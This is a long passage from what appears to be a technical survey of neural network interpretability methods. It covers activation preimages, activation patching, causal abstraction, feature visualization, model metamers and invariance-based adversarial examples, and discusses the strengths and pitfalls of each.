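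In general, two activations z and z′ have the same effect if g(z, c) = g(z′, c) for every c, where g is the rest of the network and c is everything that reaches the output without passing through the site. The output depends on c even in this tiny network. The inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 1 give the same activation, (0, 0), but the network outputs yes for the first and no for the second, because the last two numbers go through a different pair of units.

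### Routes around a site

A transformer has many such routes. Other heads in the same layer may carry a difference that one head has lost. In GPT-2 Small, several heads copy the name of the person who receives the drink, so a collision in one of them does not necessarily remove the name from the network. The difference may also remain in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, or at the positions of earlier words, which later attention heads can still read.

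The whole residual stream at the last token is a bottleneck for the next-token prediction only after the final attention step. Before that, attention can still bring in information from other positions, so identical outputs are guaranteed only if the two inputs produce the same states at every position in a layer.

The converse also fails, because a difference can be present without having any effect. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine copying a language model and adding one neuron, which is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron's preimages sort the sentences perfectly by gender, and a probe could easily decode gender from it. But the neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original.

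### Activation patching

The direct way to test for an effect is to change the activation and see what happens. In activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, the replacement comes from another input:

1. Run the network on one input, the base, and record the output.
2. Run it on another input, the source, and store the activation at the chosen site.
3. Run the base again, but overwrite the activation at the site with the stored one and let every later step proceed as usual.
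4. Compare the new output with the original.

In the hand-built network, when the base is 0, 0, 1, 1 and the source is 0, 1, 1, 1, patching the first pair of units replaces (0, 0) with (0, 1) and changes the output from yes to no. If the base is 1, 0, 1, 1 instead, the patch replaces (1, 0) with (0, 1), and the output remains no. Both patches change the activation, but only the first moves it to a class with a different effect on the output. If the base and the source had the same activation in these units, the patch would change nothing.

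An unchanged output is hard to interpret in a larger network, because another component may still be supplying the base's value. Huang and colleagues addressed this by patching cumulatively. From the preimages in their letter-counting network, they had inferred that the first layer gathers the count at the queried letter and the second layer copies it to the colon. To test this, they paired each string with one that differed in a single character before the bar, which changed the count. Only three attention outputs could have carried the count to the answer: the first layer's output at the queried letter, and both layers' outputs at the colon.

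They replaced these outputs one after another, keeping the earlier replacements in place, and after each step measured how far the network's preference had shifted from the old count to the new one. When they began with the first layer, patching the queried letter produced the whole shift, and patching the colon's second-layer output afterwards added almost nothing. When they began with the second layer, patching the colon's output produced the whole shift, and patching the queried letter afterwards added nothing.

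We would expect this result from a chain. The network computes the colon's second-layer output from the state at the queried letter, so after the first patch the colon already has the new count. Replacing the colon's output directly overrides whatever the letter contains. If half of the effect had travelled by a separate route, neither patch could have produced all of it. But the conclusion covers only the differences present in the pairs, so this experiment missed the cue from string length.

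The addition network passed a similar test. Changing both hundreds digits affected the answer's first digit through the three first-layer heads whose preimages contained hundreds digits, but not through the head whose preimages contained tens digits. That head affected the first digit when the paired inputs differed in their tens digits.

Neither patching alone nor attention weights alone would have shown what information these routes carry. Huang and colleagues needed the preimages to tell whether the colon received the letter's identity, its positions or its count.

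### Comparing the network with an algorithm

Causal abstraction extends patching from single sites to a hypothesis about the whole computation. The hypothesis is an algorithm with named intermediate variables. For the hand-built network, these are B₁ (is the first pair equal?) and B₂ (is the second pair equal?), and the output is whether B₁ and B₂ agree. We can intervene on the algorithm as well as the network, for example by running it on the base but giving B₁ its value from the source. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions always have matching results. Geiger and colleagues write this as

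τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L_i is the network under an intervention i, and H is the algorithm. Run gives the final values of all the variables, τ translates network states into algorithm states, and ω translates interventions.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation does not specify where in the network each variable is. An alignment specifies this by dividing the neurons into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable and one for neurons that correspond to nothing in the algorithm. It also gives each variable a function that computes its value from the neurons in its group. The function for B₁ groups activations by their effect. It checks whether the two units are equal, so it maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the same value.

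Trained networks rarely keep variables in separate neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map φ, a reversible function that expresses the activation in new coordinates. They swap only the coordinates assigned to a variable and then convert back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(the source's values for those coordinates, the base's values for the rest)

Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and others developed in earlier work, learns φ from examples. The researcher supplies the algorithm and decides how many coordinates each variable gets. For each base and source, the algorithm determines what the output should be after the swap, and training adjusts φ, but not the network's weights, to make the patched network give that output. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new base-source pairs on which the patched network gives the same output as the algorithm. On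 a trained network that compares pairs of objects, Geiger's group could not match the algorithm to sets of individual neurons, but they could match it after rotating the coordinates.

Unlike a preimage, a high score is evidence that the network uses a variable. But the score depends only on outputs, so the swapped coordinates may encode more than that variable. In the hand-built network, swapping the two units scores 100 percent for B₁ even though they also encode which number is larger. A preimage would show this extra information. It can also suggest which algorithm to test, whereas alignment search needs an algorithm to start with.

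Causal abstraction also supplies a standard of correctness. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for saying that something represents a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and it can misrepresent the property. An activation can't misrepresent anything under the preimage definition alone. If a string with eight v's produces an activation otherwise produced only by strings with seven, the activation encodes "seven, or this string". To call this a mistake, we need a reason to think that the network is counting. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a simple algorithm can provide that reason when it explains the network better than a more accurate algorithm that includes every exception.

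### Any network, any algorithm

The choice of φ turns out to matter a great deal. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what would happen if φ could be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as finite strings of text are.
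- The network is injective at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The counting task shows roughly why this works. Because the network is injective, φ can translate each activation into two parts, the count and a code that identifies the entire input. Suppose the base has three g's and the source has five. Replacing the base's count with the source's gives a count of five paired with the code for the base. No real input has this combination, since the base has three g's. The reverse map φ⁻¹ must turn it into some activation, and we are free to choose one that makes the network output 5. If the two counts are the same, the swap changes nothing, and the output is right because the network solves the task.

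We could do the same for any other variable that an algorithm might contain, regardless of how the network actually computes its answer. Injectivity causes this problem, as it did for exact preimages and unrestricted probes.

The theorem shows only that a suitable φ exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They first trained small networks, with three layers of 16 units each, to compare pairs. A flexible nonlinear φ matched the algorithm nearly perfectly in all three layers. A linear φ matched much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which on its own might suggest that the variables were no longer there. A flexible nonlinear φ also reached over 80 percent accuracy on a network with random weights. Guessing would give about 50 percent, since the task has only two answers.

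They then tested Pythia language models on the sentences in which one person gives something to another. The algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. But a nonlinear φ reached 100 percent on randomly initialised models of every size. These models had learned nothing, so the map itself must have computed the order of the names and produced activations that led to the right answers.

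For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. A linear map's score followed the model's improvement much more closely. This seems like a good reason to prefer the linear map, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify the intuition formally. The linear map's score was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task.

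Their main caveat is that a map may not work on new inputs. The theorem relies on perfect knowledge of the network and its activations, which they describe as extreme overfitting, and it does not guarantee that anyone can learn φ from limited data. One of their algorithms stayed near 50 percent with every map they tried. The maps in the main experiments worked on held-out sentences but failed when the training and test sentences used different names. A map that captured the network's own variable for the order of the names should work whatever the names are.

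### Is generalisation enough?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They compare it to an old argument in philosophy that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. They would still say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some φ matches the two, because φ lets us control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such match explains something.

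For Geiger and colleagues, a good explanation predicts what will happen in cases we haven't seen. Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces, and we explain this by saying the child judges whether the two items in each pair are the same. Then we should expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows too. An elaborate φ fitted to shapes and faces would give no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues also cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how language models will behave on new versions of a task.

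This is a sensible standard, and it fits what happened with the unseen names, but it can't be a guarantee. The discussion of *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* includes a short construction showing that, for any abstraction that holds on n inputs, another network can behave identically on all n and violate the abstraction on the next one. Ruling out such networks requires assumptions about what training produces.

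Others have looked for different restrictions on φ. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes taking the variables from established rules of grammar and sound. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid naming an algorithm. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if the same networks implement both, and they estimate this by comparing the activations of many variants of each network. On hand-coded networks for detecting permutations, this distinguished methods based on sorting from methods based on counting. However, they compare activations by measuring how well a linear map converts one set into the other, so their approach still assumes linearity.

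### Linear maps can also mislead

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found that requiring the map to be linear is not a sufficient safeguard. Their extra neuron for gender shows how a linear map can create the appearance of a variable that the network does not use.

Suppose we describe each activation by two numbers. The first is the value of the gender neuron, which has no outgoing connections, and we can scale it so that the two genders are far apart. The second is a direction that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural, with negative values for singular. A sentence about one man is at (−3, −1) and a sentence about one woman is at (3, −1). Now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, so that one of the new coordinates combines gender and number equally. Taking that coordinate from the woman's sentence and putting it into the man's adds 3 to both of his original numbers:

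(−3, −1) + (3, 3) = (0, 2)

The second number is now positive, so the network predicts a plural verb. In this test, the subject's gender appears to control the verb, although nothing in the network connects them. If the genders were at −1 and 1, the swap would add only 1 to each number, giving (0, 0), which is on the boundary between singular and plural. A general linear map can stretch the coordinates as well as rotate them, so it can make up for a smaller gap between the genders. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. They call the result a parasite feature.

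They produced this effect in Pythia-1B, without adding a neuron, by learning a map under which the subject's gender controlled the verb's number. They found a less obvious case in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 percent accuracy. Researchers had proposed, as part of a benchmark, that the model has a variable for carrying the one, but rotations had failed to find it. A rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates appeared to find it. For example, inserting "no carry" into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

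When they deleted those two coordinates, however, the model still got 98.8 percent of the sums right, compared with an average of 99.12 percent when they deleted random pairs. They could also use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which has nothing to do with carrying. Models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts, so the small drop does not prove that addition never uses these coordinates, but together the results are strong evidence that it doesn't. They leave open whether the model represents the carry in some other, nonlinear way.

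Similar disputes go back to 2023, when Aleksandar Makelov and others described "interpretability illusions" in which a patch works by combining a direction that has no effect with one that is normally inactive. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that this definition can also count intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues instead require that the two directions be causally unrelated, but they define this only informally. The requirement is clear enough for gender and verb number, but much less clear for a carry and a sum.

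A preimage can help decide such cases. In the example with the man and the woman, we could look only at the coordinate that controls the verb and collect the inputs that set it to −1. These would include sentences about both men and women, so nothing that reads only this coordinate could depend on gender. The patch changed the coordinate in a way that changing the gender in the input never would.

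### Features of the activations or of the model

A broader objection to studying the activations at one site in isolation is that it may find features of the activations instead of the model. Activations inherit structure from the data, including structure the network never uses. Suppose every input is a pair (x, y) on some complicated curve, and the network treats x and y as unrelated. The curve will still show up in the activations, and an investigator may mistake it for something the network has learned.

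Computation also produces by-products that the network doesn't use. For example, ten rectified units might each compute a simple function of a number x, and the next layer might add them up with suitable weights to approximate x². Only that weighted sum matters, but the activation also varies in other directions, and the activation alone doesn't show which direction is useful.

Sparse autoencoders provide a third example. Suppose a layer represents red and blue squares and circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An autoencoder will tend to learn a component for each of the four combinations, because then only one has to be active at a time. If it learned separate components for colours and shapes, two would have to be active.

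Defenders of these methods reply that one can check a feature by changing or removing it and seeing whether the output changes. This is worth doing, but a direction close to the one the network uses would often pass too, and it isn't always clear what the output should be after the change. Defenders also argue that "red square" and "red circle" are still useful features to know about, since we can add their effects together to get the effect of red. But individual neurons also contain all the information, and the hard part is finding the breakdown that later layers use. Studying the weights instead isn't enough either, because even if we know exactly how a classifier separates A from B, we learn nothing about its safety unless we know what A and B are.

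Preimages avoid some of this problem because taking the preimage of a whole activation doesn't require breaking it into parts. The preimage for a red square contains red squares whether the network stores one variable or two. The problem returns if one splits the activation into blocks, as Huang and Hahn did.

Structure in the data can make a preimage misleading. If a site retains only x, and we compare only points on the curve, inputs with the same x may all have the same y, so the activation will seem to encode y. Adding points off the curve corrects this, but it also means testing the network on inputs unlike the ones it normally receives.

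The by-products are a more serious problem. If the ten units together distinguish 3 from −3, the preimage of their activation for 3 excludes −3, so by the definition the activation encodes the sign. That is correct, but it gives the wrong impression that the network uses the sign, when the next layer's weighted sum is about 9 for both numbers.

One can reduce the gap by taking what a later component reads as the site. In this example, the site becomes the weighted sum, whose preimage includes both 3 and −3 within a small tolerance. In a transformer, each attention head reads the residual stream through fixed matrices, so one could use the result of that multiplication as the site. The preimage then describes only what reaches that head, and another head may weight the same numbers differently and recover the sign.

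## Matching an activation instead of maximizing it

Text changes only in whole tokens, so Huang and colleagues had to train a decoder to find matching inputs. Pixels vary almost continuously, so one can start from any picture and adjust it gradually until the network responds as desired. Researchers have mostly done this to find the picture that makes a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible, which is called feature visualization. The strongest response is only one of the unit's possible values, so the resulting picture does not fully show what the unit encodes.

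### Finding the strongest response

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the usual procedure for maximizing an activation, which is gradient ascent on the input. The procedure starts with an image of random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's response, and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the response. It repeats the last two steps many times without altering the network's weights. The target can be a single neuron, a channel (the same neuron applied at every position in the image), or the network's score for a class such as "cat".

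Without further constraints, the result is mostly fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly but doesn't resemble anything recognizable. One remedy is to blur the image at each step or penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, though this also suppresses real edges. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain. Restricting the search to images that a generative model can produce gives the most realistic pictures, but then it may be unclear which details come from the unit and which from the generative model.

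Searching photographs for the ones that excite the unit most can leave it unclear what the unit responds to. Photographs of boats also contain water, so a unit that responds to them might be responding to either. An optimized image can separate the two because it doesn't have to include both.

However, optimization usually gives only one extreme example. For one unit, Olah and colleagues produced an image that seemed to show the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When they optimized several images at once and also favoured differences between them, some had no eyes, so the unit seemed to respond mainly to the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars.

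### Why the maximum says little about the middle

Even a varied set of such images covers only the top of the unit's range. Suppose x and y are the brightnesses of two pixels, each between 0 and 1, and compare the linear unit 3x + 4y with another unit, 6x + y:

| Input | 3x + 4y | 6x + y |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 7 | 7 |

Both units respond most strongly to (1, 1) and most weakly to (0, 0), so feature visualization cannot distinguish them. But they group the other inputs differently. The first unit outputs 3.5 for both (0, 7/8) and (1, 1/8), while the second outputs 0.875 for one and 6.125 for the other.

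If we limited the length of the vector (x, y) instead of each pixel's brightness, the input that most activates the first unit would point in the direction (3, 4). Someone who knew that the unit was linear could then work out its whole partition. But most units in a deep network are not linear functions of the image, so the input that most activates a unit doesn't determine its partition.

To find inputs that share a middling value, one has to change the objective. Let z be the activation that a reference image produces at some site. Instead of increasing a unit's response, we adjust the pixels to reduce

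‖f(x) − z‖ / ‖z‖

This is gradient descent on the normalized Euclidean distance that Huang and colleagues used for their smaller networks. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted image networks with a similar objective. Once the distance is at most ε, the new image is in the ε-preimage of z, so its differences from the reference change the site's activation by at most ε in normalized distance.

Some methods partly match an activation and partly maximize it. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) collects activations from a million photographs, groups similar ones, and constructs an image for the average of each group. The objective favors activations that point in the same direction as the average, but also large ones, so the image's activation need not equal the average. The average of several activations can also have an empty preimage, meaning that no image produces it.

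### How feature visualizations can mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose feature visualizations were unrelated to their normal behaviour. In one design, they trained a small classifier to distinguish photographs from the synthetic images that arise during optimization, and used it to switch a unit between two functions. The unit responded to feathers in photographs but produced a picture of a donut under feature visualization. They did the same throughout the last layer of the image network Inception-V1, and its accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. In another network, they made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

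These effects require tampering with a network, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary Inception-V1. They generated an image for each class and compared its activations with those of real photographs of that class. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, an image generated for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an aeroplane would be. The similarity increased only in the last third. This is good evidence that the network processes these images differently from photographs, although the test covered only one visualization method and one network.

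They also proved a general version of the problem in the table. Suppose we know a unit's minimum and maximum outputs and the inputs that produce them, and have to predict its output for a new input. If we always guess the midpoint, our error is at most half the unit's range, and no rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, or even for linear functions of more than one input. In the table, the output for (1, 0) is closer to the minimum for one unit and closer to the maximum for the other. A visualization can still suggest a correct hypothesis. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it.

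Later work has mainly tried to make the pictures more natural. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes MACO, a method that fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at its average in real images and adjusts only how the frequencies line up. *VITAL* (2025) instead adjusts an image until the distribution of its features resembles that of real images, which is closer to matching than to maximizing. In two studies, people found its pictures easier to interpret. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects that hand-designed constraints can introduce biases from outside the network, and proposes a different way to keep the images natural. However, a clearer picture is not necessarily more accurate.

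### Metamers in colour vision

Vision scientists studied matching inputs long before anyone inverted a neural network. The spectrum of a light is the amount of energy it has at each wavelength. If we divide the visible range into 30 bands, a spectrum becomes a list of 30 numbers. Human colour vision depends on three types of cone cell. Each type's response is roughly a weighted sum of the 30 numbers, so the cones reduce the spectrum to three numbers.

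Two lights with different spectra look the same under the same viewing conditions if they produce the same three sums. Such lights are called metamers, and in the terms used here they belong to the same preimage. A screen can therefore show yellow by mixing red and green light, even if the mixture contains none of the wavelengths that look yellow on their own. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) recounts how experiments with metamers led to the discovery that the eye has three types of colour sensor.

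### Metamers for image and sound networks

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to trained networks by constructing model metamers, which are inputs that differ from a reference input but produce nearly the same activation. They started from white noise and took 24,000 steps of gradient descent on the distance above. They didn't constrain whether the result looked natural, so it could differ from the reference in any way that kept the activation nearly the same.

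They accepted a metamer only if its activation matched the reference's much more closely than the activations of random pairs from the training data matched each other. They set this threshold by comparing a million such pairs on three measures of similarity. The network also had to give the metamer and the reference the same label. In networks where information can bypass a layer, they matched activations only at points where all the routes had merged, so the later stages received nearly the same information from both inputs.

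If the network discards only information that people don't use to recognize objects, then people should be able to recognize its metamers. Feather and colleagues asked people to classify the metamers, not to judge whether they looked identical to the originals. A person can notice many differences that don't matter for recognizing a bear, and a network trained only to recognize objects doesn't have to preserve them.

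The image test used metamers of 400 photographs. Each image appeared for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of noise, and the participant chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle or truck. Guessing would be right about 6 percent of the time. In an earlier laboratory version, people classified 89 percent of ordinary photographs correctly, and the online participants did about as well or better. In the sound test, participants heard two seconds of speech and identified the middle word from a list of 793, so guessing would almost never succeed.

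People could usually recognize metamers from the early stages, which closely resembled the originals. Recognition fell as the matched stage got deeper, and was close to chance for the last stages of the ten standard image networks. Many of these images looked like noise, and people's mistakes showed no reliable pattern. People's recognition of speech metamers also fell sharply for both sound networks. The networks still classified the metamers as they did the originals.

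So near the end of such a network, an image in which nobody can see a bear can produce almost the same activation as a photograph of one. If the input set includes every possible image, the activation does not encode anything people would need to recognize the bear. The match isn't exact, and a later stage could in principle amplify the remaining difference, but the difference never grew enough to change the network's label.

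Feather and colleagues found much the same decline in networks trained without labels, which learn to give similar activations to different crops of one photograph, so training with labels was not the cause. They also tested networks trained to rely less on texture and more on shape. This training makes a network's judgements more like people's, but it did not make the metamers easier to recognize.

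### What adversarial training changed

Adversarial training repeatedly searches for a tiny change to an input that makes the network give the wrong answer, then trains the network to answer correctly despite it. People recognized metamers from image networks trained this way much more often, although still less often than natural images. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect.

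The sound networks improved too, especially when the training changed the cochleagram instead of the raw waveform. A cochleagram represents a sound's energy at each frequency over time, roughly as the inner ear does.

Among 25 adversarially trained image networks, resistance to adversarial changes correlated only weakly with how recognizable the metamers were (0.31), and the correlation could easily have been due to chance. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an early image network, that resisted adversarial changes equally well. The one that filtered out fine detail before each reduction in resolution had much more recognizable metamers than the one that began with a stage modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex.

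An adversarial change alters the network's activation but has little effect on what people perceive, whereas a metamer contains changes that people notice but that barely affect the activation, so fixing one problem need not fix the other. It remains unclear why adversarial training helps with both.

### Whether other networks recognize them

Feather and colleagues then showed each network's metamers to other networks. The other networks generally failed to recognize late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50, a widely used image network, but did better with those from adversarially trained versions. Across 219 stages of image networks and 144 stages of sound networks, the metamers that people recognized were largely the ones that other networks recognized. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network rather than required by the task.

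People may have these peculiarities too, but nobody can check directly, because making someone's metamers would require access to their brain activity. Feather and colleagues reply that changes in training and design reduced the peculiarities in networks, so a recognition system need not have them. That seems right, but it leaves open whether people have them.

They also suggest that the brain may keep different inputs distinct. It could represent an object's identity and orientation along separate directions, and a later step could read only the identity. Someone could then recognize a bear from any angle even though each angle produced a different activation. If so, networks and brains may differ more in how much information they discard before recognizing an object than in what they recognize.

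Recognizable metamers are not enough to show that a network resembles human vision. A function that returned its input unchanged would also produce recognizable metamers, since its only exact metamer of a photograph is the photograph itself.

### Matching several networks at once

If each network ignores different things, an image that matches several networks should be easier to recognize. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this by adjusting an image to match one network at a time, rotating to the next every ten steps. With groups of convolutional networks, about 42 percent of late-stage metamers were recognizable to other networks on average. In most of their earlier experiments, the figure was usually below 20 percent.

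We should expect some improvement, because an image that matches four networks must lie in all four ε-preimages, and their intersection is no larger than any one of them. But the number of networks can't fully explain the improvement, since groups of four ordinary vision transformers didn't produce recognizable late-stage metamers. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified. Lukas and colleagues measured recognition only with networks, so the results for people might differ.

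In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) fitted models that used each of 80 image networks, from 15 families, to predict eight people's brain responses to photographs. They then made 9,000 metamers, each designed to preserve the predictions of every model in one family, and tested them on the other families.

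The average error was 0.09 within a family and 0.41 between families, on a scale where 0 means identical predictions and 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated photographs. The errors between families also depended on which family was used to make the metamers and which was tested on them. Metamers made with VGG preserved other families' predictions fairly well, but other families' metamers didn't preserve VGG's. MobileNet showed the reverse pattern.

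We would expect such an asymmetry if network A's partition were finer than network B's, because all of A's exact metamers would then also be metamers for B, while some of B's would not be metamers for A. VGG may therefore keep distinctions that other families discard. However, the families contained between 1 and 15 networks, and matching more networks constrains an image more. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that this, or differences in how easy the families are to match, could explain part of the asymmetry.

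### Metamers of graphs

*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to networks that process graphs. A graph consists of nodes, such as scientific papers, and connections between them, such as citations. Each node also has a list of features, such as the words a paper contains.

An experiment kept a graph's connections fixed and adjusted random node features to match the first-layer activations that the original features produced. On the Cora graph, one standard network gave 96 percent of the nodes the same label as before, although the new features had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 to the originals.

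They explain this by counting dimensions. If a node's input has d numbers and small changes to it can move the activation in r independent directions, then the input can change in d − r independent directions while the activation stays approximately the same. For the linear unit, there is 2 − 1 = 1 such direction, which runs along each line. Making the layer wider can increase r, and Xu and colleagues found that wider layers were sensitive to more changes in their input.

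They call the networks excessively invariant, a judgment that requires a standard for which differences should matter. People can say whether an image shows a bear, but they have no comparable intuition about a long list of word features. Xu and colleagues instead used cosine similarity, which treats every feature as equally important.

When they varied the connections instead of the features, only about 80 percent of the labels stayed the same, and they concluded that structural metamers don't seem to exist for the two networks they tested. Failing to find a metamer is weaker evidence than finding one, because the search itself may have failed. Connections are either present or absent, which makes gradient descent harder.

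### Searching for human metamers directly

Kamao and colleagues reversed the procedure by starting with a photograph and measuring how far it could change before people noticed. They took the directions of change from an adversarially trained ResNet50, based on statistics of its activations at an early, a middle and a late layer. In each trial, a participant saw the original and an altered version, then saw one of them again and had to say which it was. The next alteration was smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake. They used the responses to estimate the size of change at which a person would be right 70.7 percent of the time.

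Their eight participants were least sensitive to changes based on the early layer. Those images had to differ more from the originals before people noticed, both on the network's own scale and by several measures of image similarity. Feather and colleagues found the largest discrepancies in late layers, but they tested whether people can disregard changes that don't affect the network's response, while Kamao and colleagues tested whether people notice changes that do. The results are compatible because a late layer can do badly on the first test and well on the second.

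### The objection that metamers are unnatural

Training on photographs doesn't teach a network to process noise sensibly, so we may learn little about how it processes photographs from a metamer that looks like noise. Ono and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work. It resembles Geirhos and colleagues' criticism of feature visualization, and metamers also produce different activations from the original in the layers before the match. From the matched stage onwards, though, a metamer produces almost the same activations as the original, which isn't true of a feature visualization.

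Feather and colleagues tried to make AlexNet's metamers look more natural by penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels, as Mahendran and Vedaldi had done. People recognized the resulting images more often, but still less often than metamers from an adversarially trained AlexNet. The penalty also tended to worsen the match between activations. They left it out of their main experiments because it can hide what they wanted to measure. A bear might be visible in an image partly because of the penalty, and not only because of the activation being matched.

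I think the disagreement is mostly about the input set X. The late activation for a bear doesn't encode the bear's visible appearance if X contains every possible image. But if X contains only photographs, all the matches may show bears, and then the same activation does encode that there is a bear.

The purpose of the study should determine which set of inputs to search. Photographs are enough to explain how a network normally sorts photographs. If someone might construct inputs to deceive the network, there is no reason to exclude unnatural ones. If the set is intermediate, such as the images a particular generative model can produce, repeating the search with a different generative model is worthwhile.

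## Searching for differences that matter but leave the network unchanged

A metamer shows that a network ignores some difference between two inputs, which is often the right behaviour. A network that classifies animals should ignore the colour of the sky but not the change from a goose to a dog. A difference that leaves an activation unchanged within the chosen tolerance is a collapsed distinction. It is a blind spot if it also matters for the task or for safety. To find blind spots, we need a standard for which differences matter and a search that targets those differences.

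### Two kinds of adversarial example

Most research on deceptive inputs looks for the opposite fault. In the familiar kind of adversarial example, someone alters an image so slightly that people see no change, but the network gives a different answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, set a second kind beside it. Let D(x) be the class that the network chooses for an input x, and let o(x) be the true class according to an oracle, which in practice usually means a person. Someone starts from a correctly classified x and constructs x*:

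| Kind of adversarial example | What the network does | What the oracle does |
|---|---|---|
| perturbation-based | changes its decision: D(x*) ≠ D(x) | keeps the class: o(x*) = o(x) |
| invariance-based | stays the same: G(x*) = G(x) | changes the class: o(x*) ≠ o(x) |

G can stand for the decision itself, for the scores behind it, or for the activation at an earlier layer.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, a later paper by the same group (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), gives an example that can be worked by hand. Every input is a point on one of two spheres centered at the origin in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to identify which sphere the point is on. The classifier ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates, measures the length of the remaining 490, and outputs "outer" if that length exceeds a threshold, say 1.15.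 Ten coordinates usually account for only about 2 percent of a point's squared length, so the classifier gets nearly every random point right.

Increasing only the ignored coordinates of a point on the inner sphere until it reaches the outer sphere changes its true class but not the classifier's output. The result is an invariance-based adversarial example. A point on the outer sphere stays there if length shifts from its visible coordinates to its ignored ones while the total remains 1.3. Once the visible length falls below 1.15, the classifier switches to "inner", which makes the point a perturbation-based adversarial example.

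Both procedures end at a point on the outer sphere with too little of its length in the visible coordinates. The network makes the same mistake there whichever procedure we use, so the point can be either kind of adversarial example, depending on which reference point we compare it with.

The choice of search still matters, because someone who tried only one kind of attack would have declared half the inputs safe. A point that stays on the inner sphere has a visible length of at most 1, so no perturbation-based attack can succeed from there. If we move an outer point to the inner sphere, the classifier correctly changes its answer, so no invariance-based attack can succeed from the outer sphere.

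### Activations, scores and decisions

How much an invariance-based example reveals depends on what stays the same. A classifier ends by computing one score for each class, called a logit, and chooses the class with the highest. Because later stages can merge classes of inputs but not split them, the preimage of a whole layer's activation lies inside the logit preimage, which lies inside the decision preimage. (The symbols printed in the 2018 paper get the last inclusion backwards.)

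The decision preimage is by far the largest. Logits of (5, 1) and (2, 1) give the same decision, although the network is far more confident in the first case. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) exploits this in four models that answer questions about images, including Gemma-3-12B. Its attack adjusts an image to lower the model's estimated confidence in a correct answer, or raise it in a wrong one, and keeps only versions that leave the answer unchanged.

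When applied to a network's decisions, the definition risks becoming trivial. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that if a network mistakes an ordinary 8 for a 3, that 8 is an invariance-based adversarial example for every 3 the network classifies correctly. This would only give ordinary errors a new name, so they count an example only if it lies within a fixed distance of the reference input.

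Matching the logits is already hard without such a limit, because a thousand numbers have to agree. A match at an earlier layer is a more serious problem, because retraining only the later layers cannot fix it.

### Swapping the part that the classifier ignores

Jacobsen and colleagues built a network in which finding another image with the same logits takes one step, instead of the long search needed in an ordinary network. Every operation in their network is reversible. For example, an operation can split a list of numbers into two halves, a and b, and replace a with a + h(b), where h is any function. Subtracting h(b) restores a, even if h has no inverse.

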